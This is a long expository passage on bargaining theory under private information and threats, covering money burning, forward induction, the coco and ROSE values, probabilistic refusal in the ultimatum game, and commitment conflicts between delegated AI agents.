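If type H claimed to be type L, it would get nothing, because late data is useless to it and normal delivery would cost it as much as the data is worth. If type L claimed to be type H, it would expect to lose 0.05. The mechanism is therefore incentive compatible, and the payoffs are (0.95, 0.95, 0.95).

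No agent discards anything, because only type L accepts late delivery and it loses nothing by doing so. The purchase always happens, so the agents share the largest possible expected surplus, which is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9.

Whichever type A is, late delivery is no better for either agent than normal delivery at B's expense. With full information, adding an inferior decision like this would leave the strongly efficient points unchanged. When A has private information, adding late delivery raises the most that B can get from 1.8 to 1.9. It can also benefit both agents. They could keep the payoffs of A's two types at 1.29 and 0.64 and raise B's from 0.64 to 0.68, because they would no longer have to drop any purchases. B could then share its gain with both types of A.

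Under de Clippel's rule, however, the option hurts A. Type H's payoff falls from 1.29 to 0.95, and A's average over both types falls from 1.22 to 0.95. If A expected an arbitrator to use this rule, it would prefer that late delivery did not exist.

### More options must sometimes hurt someone

De Clippel proves that no rule can always be incentive efficient and also guarantee that new options never hurt any type of any agent. This holds even if the agents can pay each other any amount and throw money away.

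In the proof, two people each have a field and 10 hours to work. Each person is equally likely to produce 1 or 2 units an hour, and only that person knows which. In every efficient agreement, both work full time, and the productive type of each person gets exactly 10 more than the unproductive type. Without side payments, the unproductive types get 10 and the productive types get 20.

Suppose the two people instead have only a shared field, which produces 3 units per hour of joint work regardless of type. If they split the output equally, every type gets 15. If all three fields become available, a rule that never hurts anyone must give the unproductive types at least 15 each and the productive types at least 20 each, for a total of at least 70. But the expected payoffs of the four types can total at most 65. Side payments don't raise this total, because one person pays whatever the other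 receives.

De Clippel therefore weakens the requirement. New options must not hurt anyone if, under the old agreement, the agents could take payoff from any type of one agent and give it to any type of another without hurting the remaining types. The original dataset agreement doesn't meet this condition, because the agents can't lower type H's payoff of 1.29 for B's benefit without also lowering type L's. The weaker requirement thus allows type H to lose from late delivery.

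### Cash and transfers do not equalize the types

Late delivery works because it costs type H more than type L. Burning cash costs both types the same, and this makes it useless here. Suppose A has to burn an amount k after reporting L. Type L's payoff becomes b_L − a_L − k, and type H can get 2b_L − k by lying. Then

$$U_H\;\ge\;2b_L-k\;=\;2U_L+2a_L+k\;\ge\;2U_L$$

Type H still gets at least twice as much as type L. Burning cash after a report of H doesn't help either, because type H would need compensation for it.

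In another example, Salamanca Lugo replaces late delivery with a transfer, a decision in which B pays and A then hands its whole gain to B (2 for type H and 1 for type L). This leaves both types of A with nothing, so type H has no reason to imitate type L to get it. The agents no longer need to drop purchases, and B can again get as much as 1.9. But type H must still get at least twice as much as type L, so equal payoffs are still impossible. De Clippel's rule would give type H about 1.31, and type L and B about 0.66 each.

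When the agents had full information, as in Roth's problem T, transfers did more for equality than disposal did. In the dataset problem, a suitable form of disposal achieves equality, but this transfer does not.

### Why the comprehensive hull is the wrong repair

A modeller might skip these details and add all the missing points to the original feasible set, forming its comprehensive hull. The highest point in the hull with equal payoffs is about (0.64, 0.64, 0.64), which lowers type H's payoff from 1.29 to about 0.64 and leaves the other two unchanged.

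Without a decision like late delivery, the agents can't reach this point, because type H would lie. With late delivery, they can do much better, getting 0.95 each. An option that hurts type H also changes what type H can gain by lying, which changes the agreements available to type L and B. The hull leaves out this effect because it treats disposal as something that happens after the agreement and affects only the type that discards.

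The shape of the frontier changes too. Every efficient agreement in the original problem satisfies

$$0.8\,U_H+0.2\,U_L+U_B=1.8$$

Once late delivery is available, the efficient agreements satisfy

$$0.9\,U_H+0.1\,U_L+U_B=1.9$$

The weights give the rates at which the agents can trade one type's payoff against another's. A solution such as the Harsanyi value uses these rates to compare payoffs, so adding a disposal option changes the scale of comparison as well as the set of outcomes. Salamanca Lugo concludes that a model of bargaining with private information has to list the decisions, because the payoffs alone don't show what a type would get by lying.

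### Disposal of virtual utility

Salamanca Lugo instead applies free disposal to "virtual utility", a concept from Myerson. An agent's virtual utility is its payoff adjusted for the incentive it gives other types to lie. In the original dataset problem, the only lie that restricts the efficient agreements is type H's claim to be type L. If u(d, t) is A's payoff from decision d when its type is t, the virtual utilities are

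$$v(d,H)=\frac{(\lambda_H+\alpha)\,u(d,H)}{0.9},\qquad v(d,L)=\frac{\lambda_L\,u(d,L)-\alpha\,u(d,H)}{0.1}$$

Here λ_H = 0.8 and λ_L = 0.2 are the weights on the original frontier. The number α measures how much the weighted sum of payoffs would rise if type H's temptation to lie were slightly weaker, and it equals 0.1. The formulas then simplify to

$$v(d,H)=u(d,H),\qquad v(d,L)=2u(d,L)-u(d,H)$$

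B has no private information, so its virtual utility is its ordinary payoff. If B pays, type L's real payoff is 1, but its virtual utility is 2 × 1 − 2 = 0 because the same decision gives type H an incentive to lie.

Late delivery gives type L a virtual utility of 2 × 1 − 0 = 2. Discarding type H's real payoff therefore raises type L's virtual utility, which is why adding the option moved the frontier.

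By contrast, discarding one unit of type H's virtual utility when B pays, while leaving type L's at 0, requires type H's real payoff to fall from 2 to 1 and type L's from 1 to 0.5. The agents could already get these payoffs on average by tossing a coin between having B pay and dropping the purchase. Discarding therefore gives type L no new protection against imitation, and the frontier doesn't move.

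Salamanca Lugo's model allows disposal only in an imaginary version of the game, in which everyone can verify types and the agents measure payoffs in virtual utility. Every incentive-efficient agreement already maximizes total virtual utility for each type, so discarding virtual utility can't improve on it. Disposal matters only for the hypothetical deals that smaller groups would make on their own, where it plays the same role as in the earlier example of the Harsanyi value.

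Salamanca Lugo doesn't turn this imaginary disposal into real decisions, for two reasons. Converting virtual payoffs back into real ones may be impossible if some type has a weight of zero. And a new decision could change λ and α, so what counted as disposal under the old values might not under the new ones.

With only two agents, Salamanca Lugo's solution is the same as one Myerson proposed in 1984 to extend the Nash solution to private information. For the dataset, it splits the total virtual utility equally for each type of A. The total is 2 if A is type H and 0 if A is type L, which leads to real payoffs of (1, 0.5, 0.9). The agents would get the same payoffs by tossing a coin for the right to dictate the terms. If A won, it would make B pay every time, and the payoffs would be (2, 1, 0). If B won, it would make type H pay and drop the purchase with type L, and the payoffs would be (0,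 0, 1.8).

Free disposal is harmless in this imaginary game, as it was for the Nash solution with full information, but this doesn't justify assuming that agents can freely discard real payoff. Type L would also have to accept a calculation in which B's paying for a dataset is worth nothing to L, which is a lot to ask.

### A small chance of burning can reveal the type

In the dataset problem, the type with more to gain wanted to hide its type. When that type wants to prove its type instead, discarding the same good for both types can let it do so.

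Suppose B runs a data service and can give A's job either priority or standard processing. Standard processing is worth 10 to A. Priority is worth 15 if A's job is urgent (type H) and 11 if it isn't (type L), and the two types are equally likely. B gets 10 if it gives priority to an urgent job or standard processing to a non-urgent one, and 0 otherwise.

Both types of A want priority, so both would send whichever report made it more likely. B's decision therefore can't depend on A's report, and B expects only 5. If B always gives priority, the payoffs to type H, type L and B are (15, 11, 5). If B never does, they are (10, 10, 5).

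Now suppose that A can throw away everything it gets from the service without affecting B's payoff. The agents agree that B will give priority to any job that A reports as urgent, but that A will then discard its whole payoff with probability r. Type H tells the truth if

$$15(1-r)\ge10$$

and type L tells the truth if

$$10\ge11(1-r)$$

Any r between 1/11 and 1/3 satisfies both conditions. In general, if standard processing is worth u and priority adds m for type L and M for type H, the bounds are

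$$\frac{m}{u+m}\;\le\; r\;\le\;\frac{M}{u+M}$$

This is the result in Salamanca Lugo's fourth example, which requires m to be smaller than M. At r = 1/11, the payoffs are about (13.64, 10, 10). Compared with always using standard processing, B gets twice as much, type H gains 3.64 and type L loses nothing. If type L valued priority at only 10.1, r could be as low as 1%, and type H would give up only 0.15 to prove its type.

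Burning a fixed amount of cash would waste even less. If A had to burn 1 whenever it claimed to be urgent, type L would have no reason to lie, and type H would lose 1 instead of 1.36. If A could pay that 1 to B instead, the agents would waste nothing. Burning is therefore useful for screening mainly when the agents can't pay each other.

In *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, an informed sender can burn money as well as send free messages. Under a standard regularity condition, as the most the sender can burn shrinks to zero, a strict test of which equilibria are reasonable selects only the most informative equilibrium of the game without burning. The option to burn even a tiny amount can therefore affect which equilibrium a theorist should expect.

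### When the option to burn is enough

B might also learn what A is about to do from seeing A burn payoff. This is possible even if B knows all of A's payoffs, because B can still be unsure which equilibrium A expects.

Suppose A and B must each choose a data format at the same time. If both choose A's format, the payoffs are (5, 1), and if both choose B's, they are (1, 5). If they choose different formats, both get 0. Each agent would rather match the other than stick to its own format, so both matching outcomes are equilibria.

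Ben-Porath and Dekel (1992), in *Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice*, let one player publicly burn 2 units before this game. Suppose A has that option. Their argument has four steps:

1. If A burns 2 and then chooses B's format, it gets at most 1 − 2 = −1. It could get at least 0 by choosing B's format without burning, so it will never do this.
2. If B sees A burn, it should therefore expect A to choose A's format, and choose that format too. This means that A can guarantee itself 5 − 2 = 3 by burning.
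3. If A doesn't burn and chooses B's format, it gets at most 1. It won't settle for that when it could have had 3.
4. So even if A doesn't burn, B should expect A to choose A's format and match it. A gets 5 and burns nothing.

A gets its favourite outcome because it has the option to harm itself, even though it never uses that option. B infers A's next move from what A has already chosen or passed up, which game theorists call forward induction.

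#### The amounts available to burn

The option to burn a single fixed amount is not always enough to secure the better outcome. Ben-Porath and Dekel give an example where matching on one action pays 90 to each player, matching on another pays 72, and failing to match pays nothing. A player can guarantee itself 40 by randomizing between the actions with suitable odds. To rule out choosing the 72 action after burning, the player must burn at least 32. But this leaves at most 58 from the better action, which is less than 72, so not burning doesn't rule out the 72 action.

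The argument works again if the player can also burn smaller amounts, say any multiple of 10. After burning 40, the 72 action would yield at most 32, which is less than the guaranteed 40. The other player should therefore expect the 90 action, so burning 40 guarantees 50. After burning 30, the 72 action yields at most 42, so burning 30 guarantees 60. Repeating this step guarantees 70 after burning 20, 80 after burning 10, and 90 after burning nothing. Ben-Porath and Dekel prove that the argument works in any finite two-player game where the burner has a single best outcome and the other player would strictly lose by deviating from it, as long as the units are small enough.

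This requires B to follow a long chain of deductions about amounts that A never burns. The argument can also fail when there are infinitely many actions. Suppose two players each name a number between 0 and 1, and both get that number if their choices match. Burning an amount then shows only that the burner expects to get more than it burned, and every matching number remains possible.

#### Counter-signals and other objections

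The conclusion weakens one of the argument's premises. If a rational A never burns, B might reasonably take burning as evidence that A has made a mistake or reasons differently than the theory assumes, rather than that A will choose its own format.

Ben-Porath and Dekel raise a different problem, which is that B can usually burn too. If B can burn after seeing what A did, the same reasoning selects B's favourite outcome, whatever A burned. When players burn in turn, the last to burn has the advantage.

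If both players can burn payoff at the same time, the elimination argument may not guarantee cooperation even when both prefer it. In another of Ben-Porath and Dekel's games, the players get 9 each if both cooperate and 6 each if neither does, and a player who cooperates alone gets 0 while the other gets 7. If each can burn 1.5, the argument doesn't rule out the outcome where both burn and neither cooperates, which leaves each with 4.5. Both might burn because each expects cooperation only if it alone burns.

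A counter-signal also undermines the signal an agent sends by giving up an outside option. Suppose A can take a safe payoff of 2 or enter the format game. By entering, A shows that it expects more than the 1 it would get from B's format, so B should choose A's format. But if B can burn 2 after A enters, the argument leads to B's format, so A takes the safe payoff and both agents get 2.

Ariel Rubinstein objected that people don't see burning money as relevant to the game that follows. B has to connect A's unused option to the choice of format on its own, because the link isn't in the format game's payoffs.

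Ben-Porath and Dekel conclude that signalling a future action is problematic when both players can burn payoff, but that signalling a type doesn't have this weakness. B can resist A's plan to choose a format by signalling a plan of its own, but B can't change whether A's job is urgent.

Their example from the labour market combines both kinds of signal. A worker is worth 2 to a firm if highly able and 1 otherwise. Education doesn't make the worker more productive, and each unit lowers the highly able worker's payoff by 0.5 and the less able worker's by 1. After the firm sees the worker's education, both sides name a wage in steps of 0.1, and the worker gets the job only if the firm offers at least what the worker asks. A forward-induction test leaves only one outcome, in which the less able worker gets no education and a wage of 0.9, while the highly able worker gets one unit of education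 and a wage of 1.9.

The highly able worker actually burns 0.5 to prove its type. Because it could buy more education, it also gets almost the whole surplus from the firm, without burning any more. If the firm could burn money too, education could still reveal the worker's ability, but it would no longer determine the wage.

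## Power to destroy the other agent's payoff

In the models of strikes and money burning, a threat to hurt the other side works only if the agent would gain by carrying it out. Other theories assume that each agent can bind itself to a threat before the talks, and address how much the threats should change the division.

### The coco value

Suppose A and B act for two firms whose joint contract pays 5 to each. Their only decision is whether to pay each other. B's firm then finds a way to disrupt A's systems. Pressing this "button" would cost A 4 and B nothing.

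Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, propose the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, for two agents who can make binding agreements and pay each other. A's value is

$$\text{coco}_A=\tfrac12\max(u_A+u_B)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{val}(u_A-u_B)$$

The first term is half the largest joint payoff. The second is half the value of an imaginary zero-sum game in which A tries to maximize A's payoff minus B's, and B tries to minimize it. B gets the first term minus the second.

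Without the button, the coco value is (5, 5). With it, the joint payoff is still at most 10, but B can lower the difference between A's payoff and B's from 0 to −4. The value becomes (3, 7), so A pays B 2 and B leaves the button alone. If the button instead lowered only B's payoff by 4, pressing it would move the difference in A's favour. B would never press it in the imaginary game, and the value would stay at (5, 5). Being able to destroy its own payoff therefore doesn't change an agent's coco value. If pressing lowers A's payoff by d and B's by a smaller amount c, B's coco value rises by (d − c)/2.

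The difference matters because of what happens after a threat. Suppose the agents' threats would give them t_A and t_B if the talks failed, and W is the largest joint payoff. When they can pay each other, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all split the gain over the threats equally, so A gets

$$t_A+\tfrac12(W-t_A-t_B)=\tfrac12W+\tfrac12(t_A-t_B)$$

A's best threat maximizes t_A − t_B, and B's best threat minimizes it. As Kalai and Kalai point out, several earlier theories of bargaining and arbitration lead to the same answer, including those of Nash, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten, so an objection to the coco value also applies to those theories.

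The formula gives reasonable results when the threats are things the agents would do anyway. In an example from Kalai and Kalai (2011), *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, two hot-dog vendors can each go to a beach with 200 customers or an airport with 80, and they split the customers if they choose the same place. The first earns $3 per customer and the second $1. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and earn (300, 100). If the second vendor goes to the airport instead, they earn (600, 80). The coco value is (440, 240), which they reach when the first vendor pays the second 160. Each gains 140 from cooperating, and each vendor's only threat is to go to the beach, as they would without an agreement.

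B's button is different, because B has no reason to press it except to influence A. Diffractor, a pseudonymous author on the forum LessWrong, objects that the coco value encourages agents to invent new ways of hurting each other. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor gives the example of an option that its owner doesn't care about but that the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid. The owner can demand $500 for not using it. Similarly, A would pay up to 2 for a button of its own that could cost B 4, since the two buttons would cancel out and return the value to (5, 5). Both firms could then spend money on weapons and end up with the same split as before.

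A can even do worse than if the agents had never talked. Suppose pressing the button lowers B's own payoff by 1. Without talks, B doesn't press it and A gets 5, but the coco value gives A only 3.5. A would then have reason to avoid talks, or to look for an agreement that makes conflict less harmful. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) has an example of the same problem without payments, in which the Nash solution based on threats leaves one player worse off than a Nash equilibrium (an outcome where each player's action is the best response to the other's).

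### Why threat-resistance conflicts with monotonicity

Kalai and Kalai prove that, when both agents have full information, the coco value is the only rule that meets five requirements. The agents must get the largest joint payoff. Adding a constant to an agent's payoffs must add the same constant to its value. An agent that gets more than the other in every outcome must not end up with less. Adding an option that duplicates a mixture of existing ones must change nothing. Finally, gaining an option must never make an agent worse off (action monotonicity).

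The button example shows why these requirements force A to pay:

1. Suppose B's button is stuck down, so the joint contract pays (1, 5). A can switch to a second contract that pays (3, 7) whatever B does. B gets 4 more than A under either contract, so it must end up with at least 4 more. The largest total is 10, so B gets at least 7.
2. B repairs the button and can now leave it alone. B has gained an option, so it still gets at least 7, and A gets at most 3.
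3. The second contract expires. A has lost an option, so it still gets at most 3. The total is still 10, so B gets at least 7.

The agents are now back in the original situation, and a similar argument from A's side shows that B can't get more than 7. Any rule that ignores the button must break at least one of the five requirements, and Diffractor gives up action monotonicity. The second step is the doubtful one. A might well give B a lot if the button were stuck through nobody's fault, but that is no reason to give as much once B can choose not to press it.

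Diffractor's other example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver whose car has no steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent swerves. If that driver gains the ability to swerve, the opponent can demand that it sometimes do so, and the extra option leaves the driver worse off. This is Schelling's point about the power to bind oneself, and it makes action monotonicity hard to defend as a general principle.

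A commenter on Diffractor's post defended the coco reasoning by arguing that an agent free to choose any policy can choose to drive straight on if bargaining fails, so the threat doesn't depend on an absurd hypothetical. This is reasonable if agents can make such commitments. But A could equally commit to never paying to keep a button unpressed, and the coco formula allows only B's commitment.

### Looking for a fallback without threats

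Diffractor first suggested that an agent's fallback should be something it would want to do if the talks failed. The agents would use a correlated equilibrium as this fallback, or disagreement point, and split the gain over it equally. In a correlated equilibrium, the agents follow a shared random signal, and neither gains by deviating from it.

If pressing the button lowers B's payoff by 1, the only such fallback is to leave it alone, and the agents get (5, 5). If pressing it doesn't affect B's payoff, B is indifferent, so the fallback can be anything from (1, 5) to (5, 5), and the final result anything from (3, 7) to (5, 5). Diffractor considered this unsatisfactory, partly because the rule doesn't determine which fallback to use.

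Assuming that B does what is best for itself does not help either. If B loses a cent by pressing, the result is (5, 5). If B gains a cent by pressing, the fallback is (1, 5.01), and splitting the remaining gain leaves A with slightly less than 3. A two-cent change in B's preferences therefore lowers A's payoff by about 2. The commenter who defended the coco value also noted that if the fallback must be an equilibrium, agents may try to change their preferences before bargaining.

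### The ROSE value

Diffractor's later proposal, the ROSE value, avoids this jump. The name stands for "random-order surplus extraction". With two agents, it averages two imaginary games in which one agent moves first. The first mover chooses an action, possibly at random with known odds, and expects the other to respond selfishly. It then pays the other just enough to respond in the way that is best for them jointly. The most that A can extract by moving first is

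$$e_A=\max_a\Big[\max_b\,(u_A+u_B)-\max_b\,u_B\Big]$$

where a and b are the two agents' actions. B's amount, e_B, has the same formula with the agents swapped. In each game, the second mover gets whatever is left of the largest joint payoff. Averaging the two games gives

$$\text{ROSE}_A=\tfrac12\max(u_A+u_B)+\tfrac12\,(e_A-e_B)$$

This is the coco formula with extractable surplus in place of the imaginary fight. In the button example, e_A is 10 − 5 = 5. If B moves first and presses the button, the total and A's payoff both drop by 4, so B can still extract only 5. The ROSE value is (5, 5) no matter how much damage the button can do.

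The table compares the two rules. In the last row, A can also switch to the second contract, which pays (3, 7), and the button hurts A only if A doesn't switch.

| What B can do | Coco value | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |
| Lower its own payoff by 4 | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |
| Lower A's payoff by 4 for free | (3, 7) | (5, 5) |
| Lower A's payoff by 4 at a cost of 1 to itself | (3.5, 6.5) | (5, 5) |
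| Lower A's payoff by 4 and gain 0.5 from it | (2.75, 7.25) | (4.5, 5.5) |
| Lower A's payoff by 4 unless A switches contracts | (3, 7) | (4, 6) |

When B gains 0.5 by pressing, A has to compensate it for holding back, but pays only what B gives up.

The ROSE value breaks action monotonicity in the three-step argument above. Its values at the three steps are (3, 7), (4, 6) and (5, 5). B loses 1 when it gains the ability to leave A alone, and A gains 1 when its second contract expires.

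#### Threat-resistance and immunity to self-harm

Under Diffractor's narrow definition, a rule is threat-resistant if its values stay the same when every agent is given buttons that destroy other agents' payoffs, up to some limit. An agent can press these buttons without lowering its own payoff, and can combine them with any other action.

A separate condition requires that the values also stay the same if every agent can lower its own payoff to some minimum. Diffractor's reason is that agents "just won't" use this ability, which is the usual defence of free disposal. Both the coco value and the ROSE value meet this condition. The equality rules discussed earlier sometimes needed disposal to work, but they don't need it when agents can pay each other, since one agent can always hand its excess to another.

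Diffractor needs immunity to self-harm for a theorem about agents who can't pay each other. The theorem extends the weighting method behind the Harsanyi value to other rules for dividing the total. To prove that a balanced outcome exists, Diffractor first removes awkward corners from the set of possible payoffs by adding options to the game, including the option to lower one's own payoff. The proof then shrinks the other added options towards zero. Immunity to self-harm presumably ensures that adding disposal doesn't change the problem. The ROSE value fails a different condition of the theorem, so Diffractor could not show that a balanced outcome always exists under it.

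#### The proof when one agent can only pay

Suppose B chooses among several options and A can do nothing except pay B. Let m be the most B can get by acting selfishly, and W the largest joint payoff. The ROSE value then gives B m and A the remaining W − m. Diffractor shows that this is the only result consistent with threat-resistance and four other requirements: the agents must together get W, each must get at least what it can guarantee on its own, adding duplicate options must not change the result, and B must not gain by losing options.

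The proof changes B's options in four steps:

1. Give B a new option X that pays A exactly W − m and B exactly m. Remove all of B's original options that pay A less than W − m. A is now sure of W − m, and B can make sure of m. These amounts use up the whole joint payoff, so they must be the agents' values.
2. Give B buttons that destroy any amount of A's payoff or its own. By threat-resistance and immunity to self-harm, the values don't change.
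3. Restore the options removed in the first step. Each pays A less than W − m and B at most m, so B could already produce the same payoffs by choosing X and destroying the difference. The restored options are duplicates and change nothing.
4. Take away X and the buttons. B has lost options, so it can't gain, but it can still get m by acting selfishly. B therefore still gets m, and A still gets W − m.

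The third step relies on self-harm as well as threats, because some of the restored options give B less than m. The fourth step uses monotonicity only for B, which avoids the conflict with threat-resistance, since the argument for the coco value also needed A to lose an option. Diffractor has no equally convincing proof for two agents who can both act.

B gets very little credit for being helpful under this result. Kalai and Kalai describe a "sacrifice" game in which one player can give up 1 to provide the other with 3. The coco value is (1, 1), because the second player pays 2 to the first. The ROSE value is (0, 2), so the first player only gets back the 1 it gave up. A reader raised this problem with the example of a baker who has already made the bread and would get a cent for it.

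If the first player can make a conditional offer, such as "I will help only if you pay me 3", either player can demand the whole gain by moving first, and the ROSE value becomes (1, 1). But the modeller has to decide whether conditional offers count as actions, and an agent that can make them can usually make conditional threats too.

### Where threat-resistance breaks down

The last row of the table is a conditional threat. If B moves first and presses the button, A would rather switch to the contract that gives B 7. If A moves first, B has no reason to press and gets only 5. B's average is therefore 6, a gain of 1 from the threat. If the button also hurt A under the second contract, B would gain nothing. Raising the damage from 4 to 100 wouldn't help B either. Diffractor acknowledges this weakness and observes that conditional threats are rewarded in proportion to what the threatener gets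 from them, not how much they hurt. If both agents develop every possible conditional threat, which one gets its way is roughly a coin toss.

B's principal could also rewrite B's objective so that B values disrupting A at 3.9. The ROSE value would then move from (5, 5) to (1.1, 8.9), with A giving B 3.9 not to press the button. Threat-resistance doesn't rule this out, because B would now press the button for its own sake. A could treat this as a threat only if it knew where B's preferences came from.

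When agents can't pay each other, the ROSE value may also not be unique. A ROSE point is then an efficient agreement at which both agents fall equally short of their best outcomes, with their payoffs compared at the frontier's rate of exchange at that point. For the 12 cloud credits, this gives (9, 9) if both agents' payoffs have positive weight. A is 9 below its maximum of 18 and B is 3 below its maximum of 12, and these shortfalls are equal because 3 units of A's payoff trade for 1 of B's along the frontier.

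Unlike the Nash solution, this point doesn't move if B finds a way to make A lose 100 if bargaining fails. The Nash solution would move from (18, 6) to (0, 12), giving B all the credits. But Diffractor gives an example with three ROSE points, and the agents must then bargain over which one to use. Diffractor suggests repeating the procedure, with each round guaranteeing both agents a better fallback than the one before. This should converge quickly, but Diffractor has not proved that it does.

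To extend the value to larger groups, Diffractor first divided the agents into two coalitions, gave each coalition its two-agent ROSE value, and gave each agent its Shapley value, which is the average amount an agent adds to a coalition when the agents join in random order. This extension failed in an example where one player is a bomb that gets a higher payoff if it explodes.

The same payoffs fit an operator who loses 1 by keeping a server running that is worth 10 to each of nine firms. When the operator joins a coalition of some but not all of the firms, it lowers that coalition's value by 1, because the coalition takes over a cost that the other side would have borne. The operator adds −1 in eight of its ten possible positions in the order of joining and 0 in the other two, so its Shapley value is −0.8. It would do better to refuse the arrangement and switch the server off, which guarantees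 it 0.

Diffractor's final version replaces the two coalitions with orderings of all the agents. For each ordering, it calculates what each agent can extract from those behind it, then averages the results over all orderings. Every agent gets at least what it can guarantee on its own.

All this research comes from forum posts, and Diffractor presented it as unfinished. Diffractor later described a different rule that "provably evades" conditional threats, but it still needed a lot of work. As of December 2024, the later posts on Diffractor's profile were about other subjects.

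Academic work on the coco value has mostly continued to count threats. Kohlberg and Neyman's *Cooperative strategic games* defines a value for any number of players that reflects their ability to threaten each other and equals Kalai and Kalai's coco value when there are two. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) studies games that move between states depending on what the players do. In one of its extensions of the coco value, a player can gain threat power at a single stage by influencing which state comes next, even if no group smaller than the full set of players has threat power over the game as a whole. Leaving B's button out of the calculation may therefore not remove all of B's threat power if B controls what happens next.

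### Refusing an unfair offer

If a deal requires an agent's consent, that agent can destroy the other's payoff from the deal simply by refusing. *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) introduces a discussion of rational bargaining with the game of that name, in which a proposer offers a split of a fixed sum and a responder accepts or refuses it. If the responder refuses, both get nothing, so refusing disposes of the responder's own payoff and destroys the proposer's.

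A responder that cares only about its own payoff in the current game accepts any positive offer, but people often don't. CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes an experiment in which almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers rejected offers of 30%. A proposer that expects such refusals has a reason to offer more.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about decision theory and AI risk, proposed in a novel that a responder should refuse unfair offers only some of the time. *Probabilistic Negotiation* quotes and discusses this rule. Suppose the sum is 12 and the responder considers 6 each to be fair. If the proposer asks to keep k, where k is more than 6, the responder accepts with a probability just below 6/k. The proposer then expects slightly less than 6, so it would do better by offering an equal split.

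| Proposer keeps | Chance of acceptance (just below) | Responder expects | Expected waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 7 | 6/7 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 3/4 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 2/3 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 3/5 | 1.2 | 4.8 |

The responder lowers its chance of accepting a little further below 6/k as the offer gets worse, so the proposer also prefers 7:5 to 8:4. The responder destroys only enough payoff to remove the proposer's gain from an unfair offer, unlike an agent that promises to burn any share below 0.6.

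This matters most when the agents honestly disagree about what is fair. If the proposer thinks that its costs entitle it to 7, a responder that always refuses less than 6 wastes all 12 units, while one that follows the rule wastes about 1.7 on average. Diffractor also uses the idea to interpret the ROSE value. In this interpretation, each agent regards the result of moving first as fair and stops the other from getting more than that result allows. The agents then notice the waste and split the remaining gain equally, which gives the ROSE value.

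#### Objections to the rule

A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* objected that a rational proposer offers no more under this rule than it would to a responder with a fixed minimum. This is correct if the proposer knows the minimum and acts on it, since either policy then leads to 6:6. The probabilistic rule helps only with proposers that make mistakes or have a different idea of fairness. The commenter added that an optimistic proposer might also make a low offer in the hope that it is accepted by chance.

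Another difficulty is that the proposer may commit first. If it has already fixed its offer at 7:5, the responder can get 5 by accepting and expects only 4.3 by following the rule. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how many proposers adjust to it. Suppose a fraction q of proposers always offer 7:5 and the rest choose the offer that pays them best. A responder that accepts 5 or more and refuses everything else gets 5 from both kinds. With the rule, it expects

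$$\tfrac{30}{7}\,q+6\,(1-q)$$

This is more than 5 only if q is below 7/12, so the rule is worthwhile only if more than five in twelve proposers respond to incentives.

The rule also lets each agent judge what split is fair. If the responder thinks it deserves 7 and the proposer should get 5, it accepts a 7:5 offer in the proposer's favour with probability 5/7. The proposer then expects 5, the responder expects 3.6, and they waste an average of 3.4 of the 12 available. One commenter asked why a responder shouldn't demand more, for example by accepting with a probability equal to the square of its share. That demand backfires because the proposer's best reply is to offer two thirds, which the responder accepts only 4/9 of the time, so the responder again expects about 3.6. A better-designed greedy schedule of acceptance probabilities could still exploit a proposer that takes the schedule as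 given.

Refusal must also be final. Suppose the proposer can respond to a refusal by offering 6:6 at no cost. If it opens with 7:5, it gets 7 with probability 6/7 and 6 otherwise, an average of about 6.9. If the responder might ever accept 7:5, the proposer has a reason to offer it, so the responder would have to refuse it every time. In most negotiations, agents can make new offers, though delay may make a second offer less valuable.

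The other side also has to believe that the responder is following its stated odds. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes a version of the rule that its author tried at work. The author promised to stay in the job with certainty after the best performance rating, with 90% probability after an average one, and with lower probabilities after worse ones. The rating was average, so the author rolled a ten-sided die, and the result was to stay. The boss didn't see the roll, although the author had offered to commit to a random number in advance. The approach worked in a financial risk team, but a commenter warned that colleagues elsewhere might see it as a nasty trick and stop trusting the person who used it.

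In July 2026, forum users were still debating whether rejecting an unfair offer is a threat. A responder that refuses a 7:5 split gives up 5 to deprive the proposer of 7, and it does so only because a policy of refusing affects what proposers offer. Refusal resembles B's button in that respect, but it leaves the proposer with what it had before the offer, while the button leaves A with less than it had before B made any demand. This distinction depends on agreeing what each side would have had without the other, and agents that disagree about what is fair may disagree about that too.

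## Deliberately inefficient agreements between delegated agents

Agents that disagree about what is fair may commit to incompatible demands before they can compare them. A 2026 research agenda on conflict between AI systems from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group, gives the example of two AI agents dividing a resource, each able to lock a successor agent into demanding 60% of it. If each agent needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has. This is the same deadlock as when A and B both promised to burn any share below 0.6. Either agent could promise to drop its demand if the other's turned out to be incompatible, but the other would then have a reason to demand more.

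*A high-level model of AI bargaining*, by Anthony DiGiovanni (June 2026), gives a more general account. Before the talks, each agent can bind itself to a program that determines its demands and what it does if bargaining fails. It can also narrow its choice of program in stages, take time to prepare, or open and close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments. An agent might close a channel to show that an early commitment by the other side can't influence it, like Schelling's party that can't be reached. Bargaining begins once each agent knows the other's program. DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents predicted each other's programs correctly, so their demands may already be incompatible.

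### Improving every outcome without choosing one

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents play a game that leaves none of them worse off, however they would have played the original game. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022 for principals who delegate a game to representatives and can't predict how the representatives will play it.

*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024) gives the example of two parties that would otherwise fight over a territory. They could instead hold a lottery in which each party's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. They would avoid the losses from fighting without settling who has the better claim, although they would have to agree on the odds.

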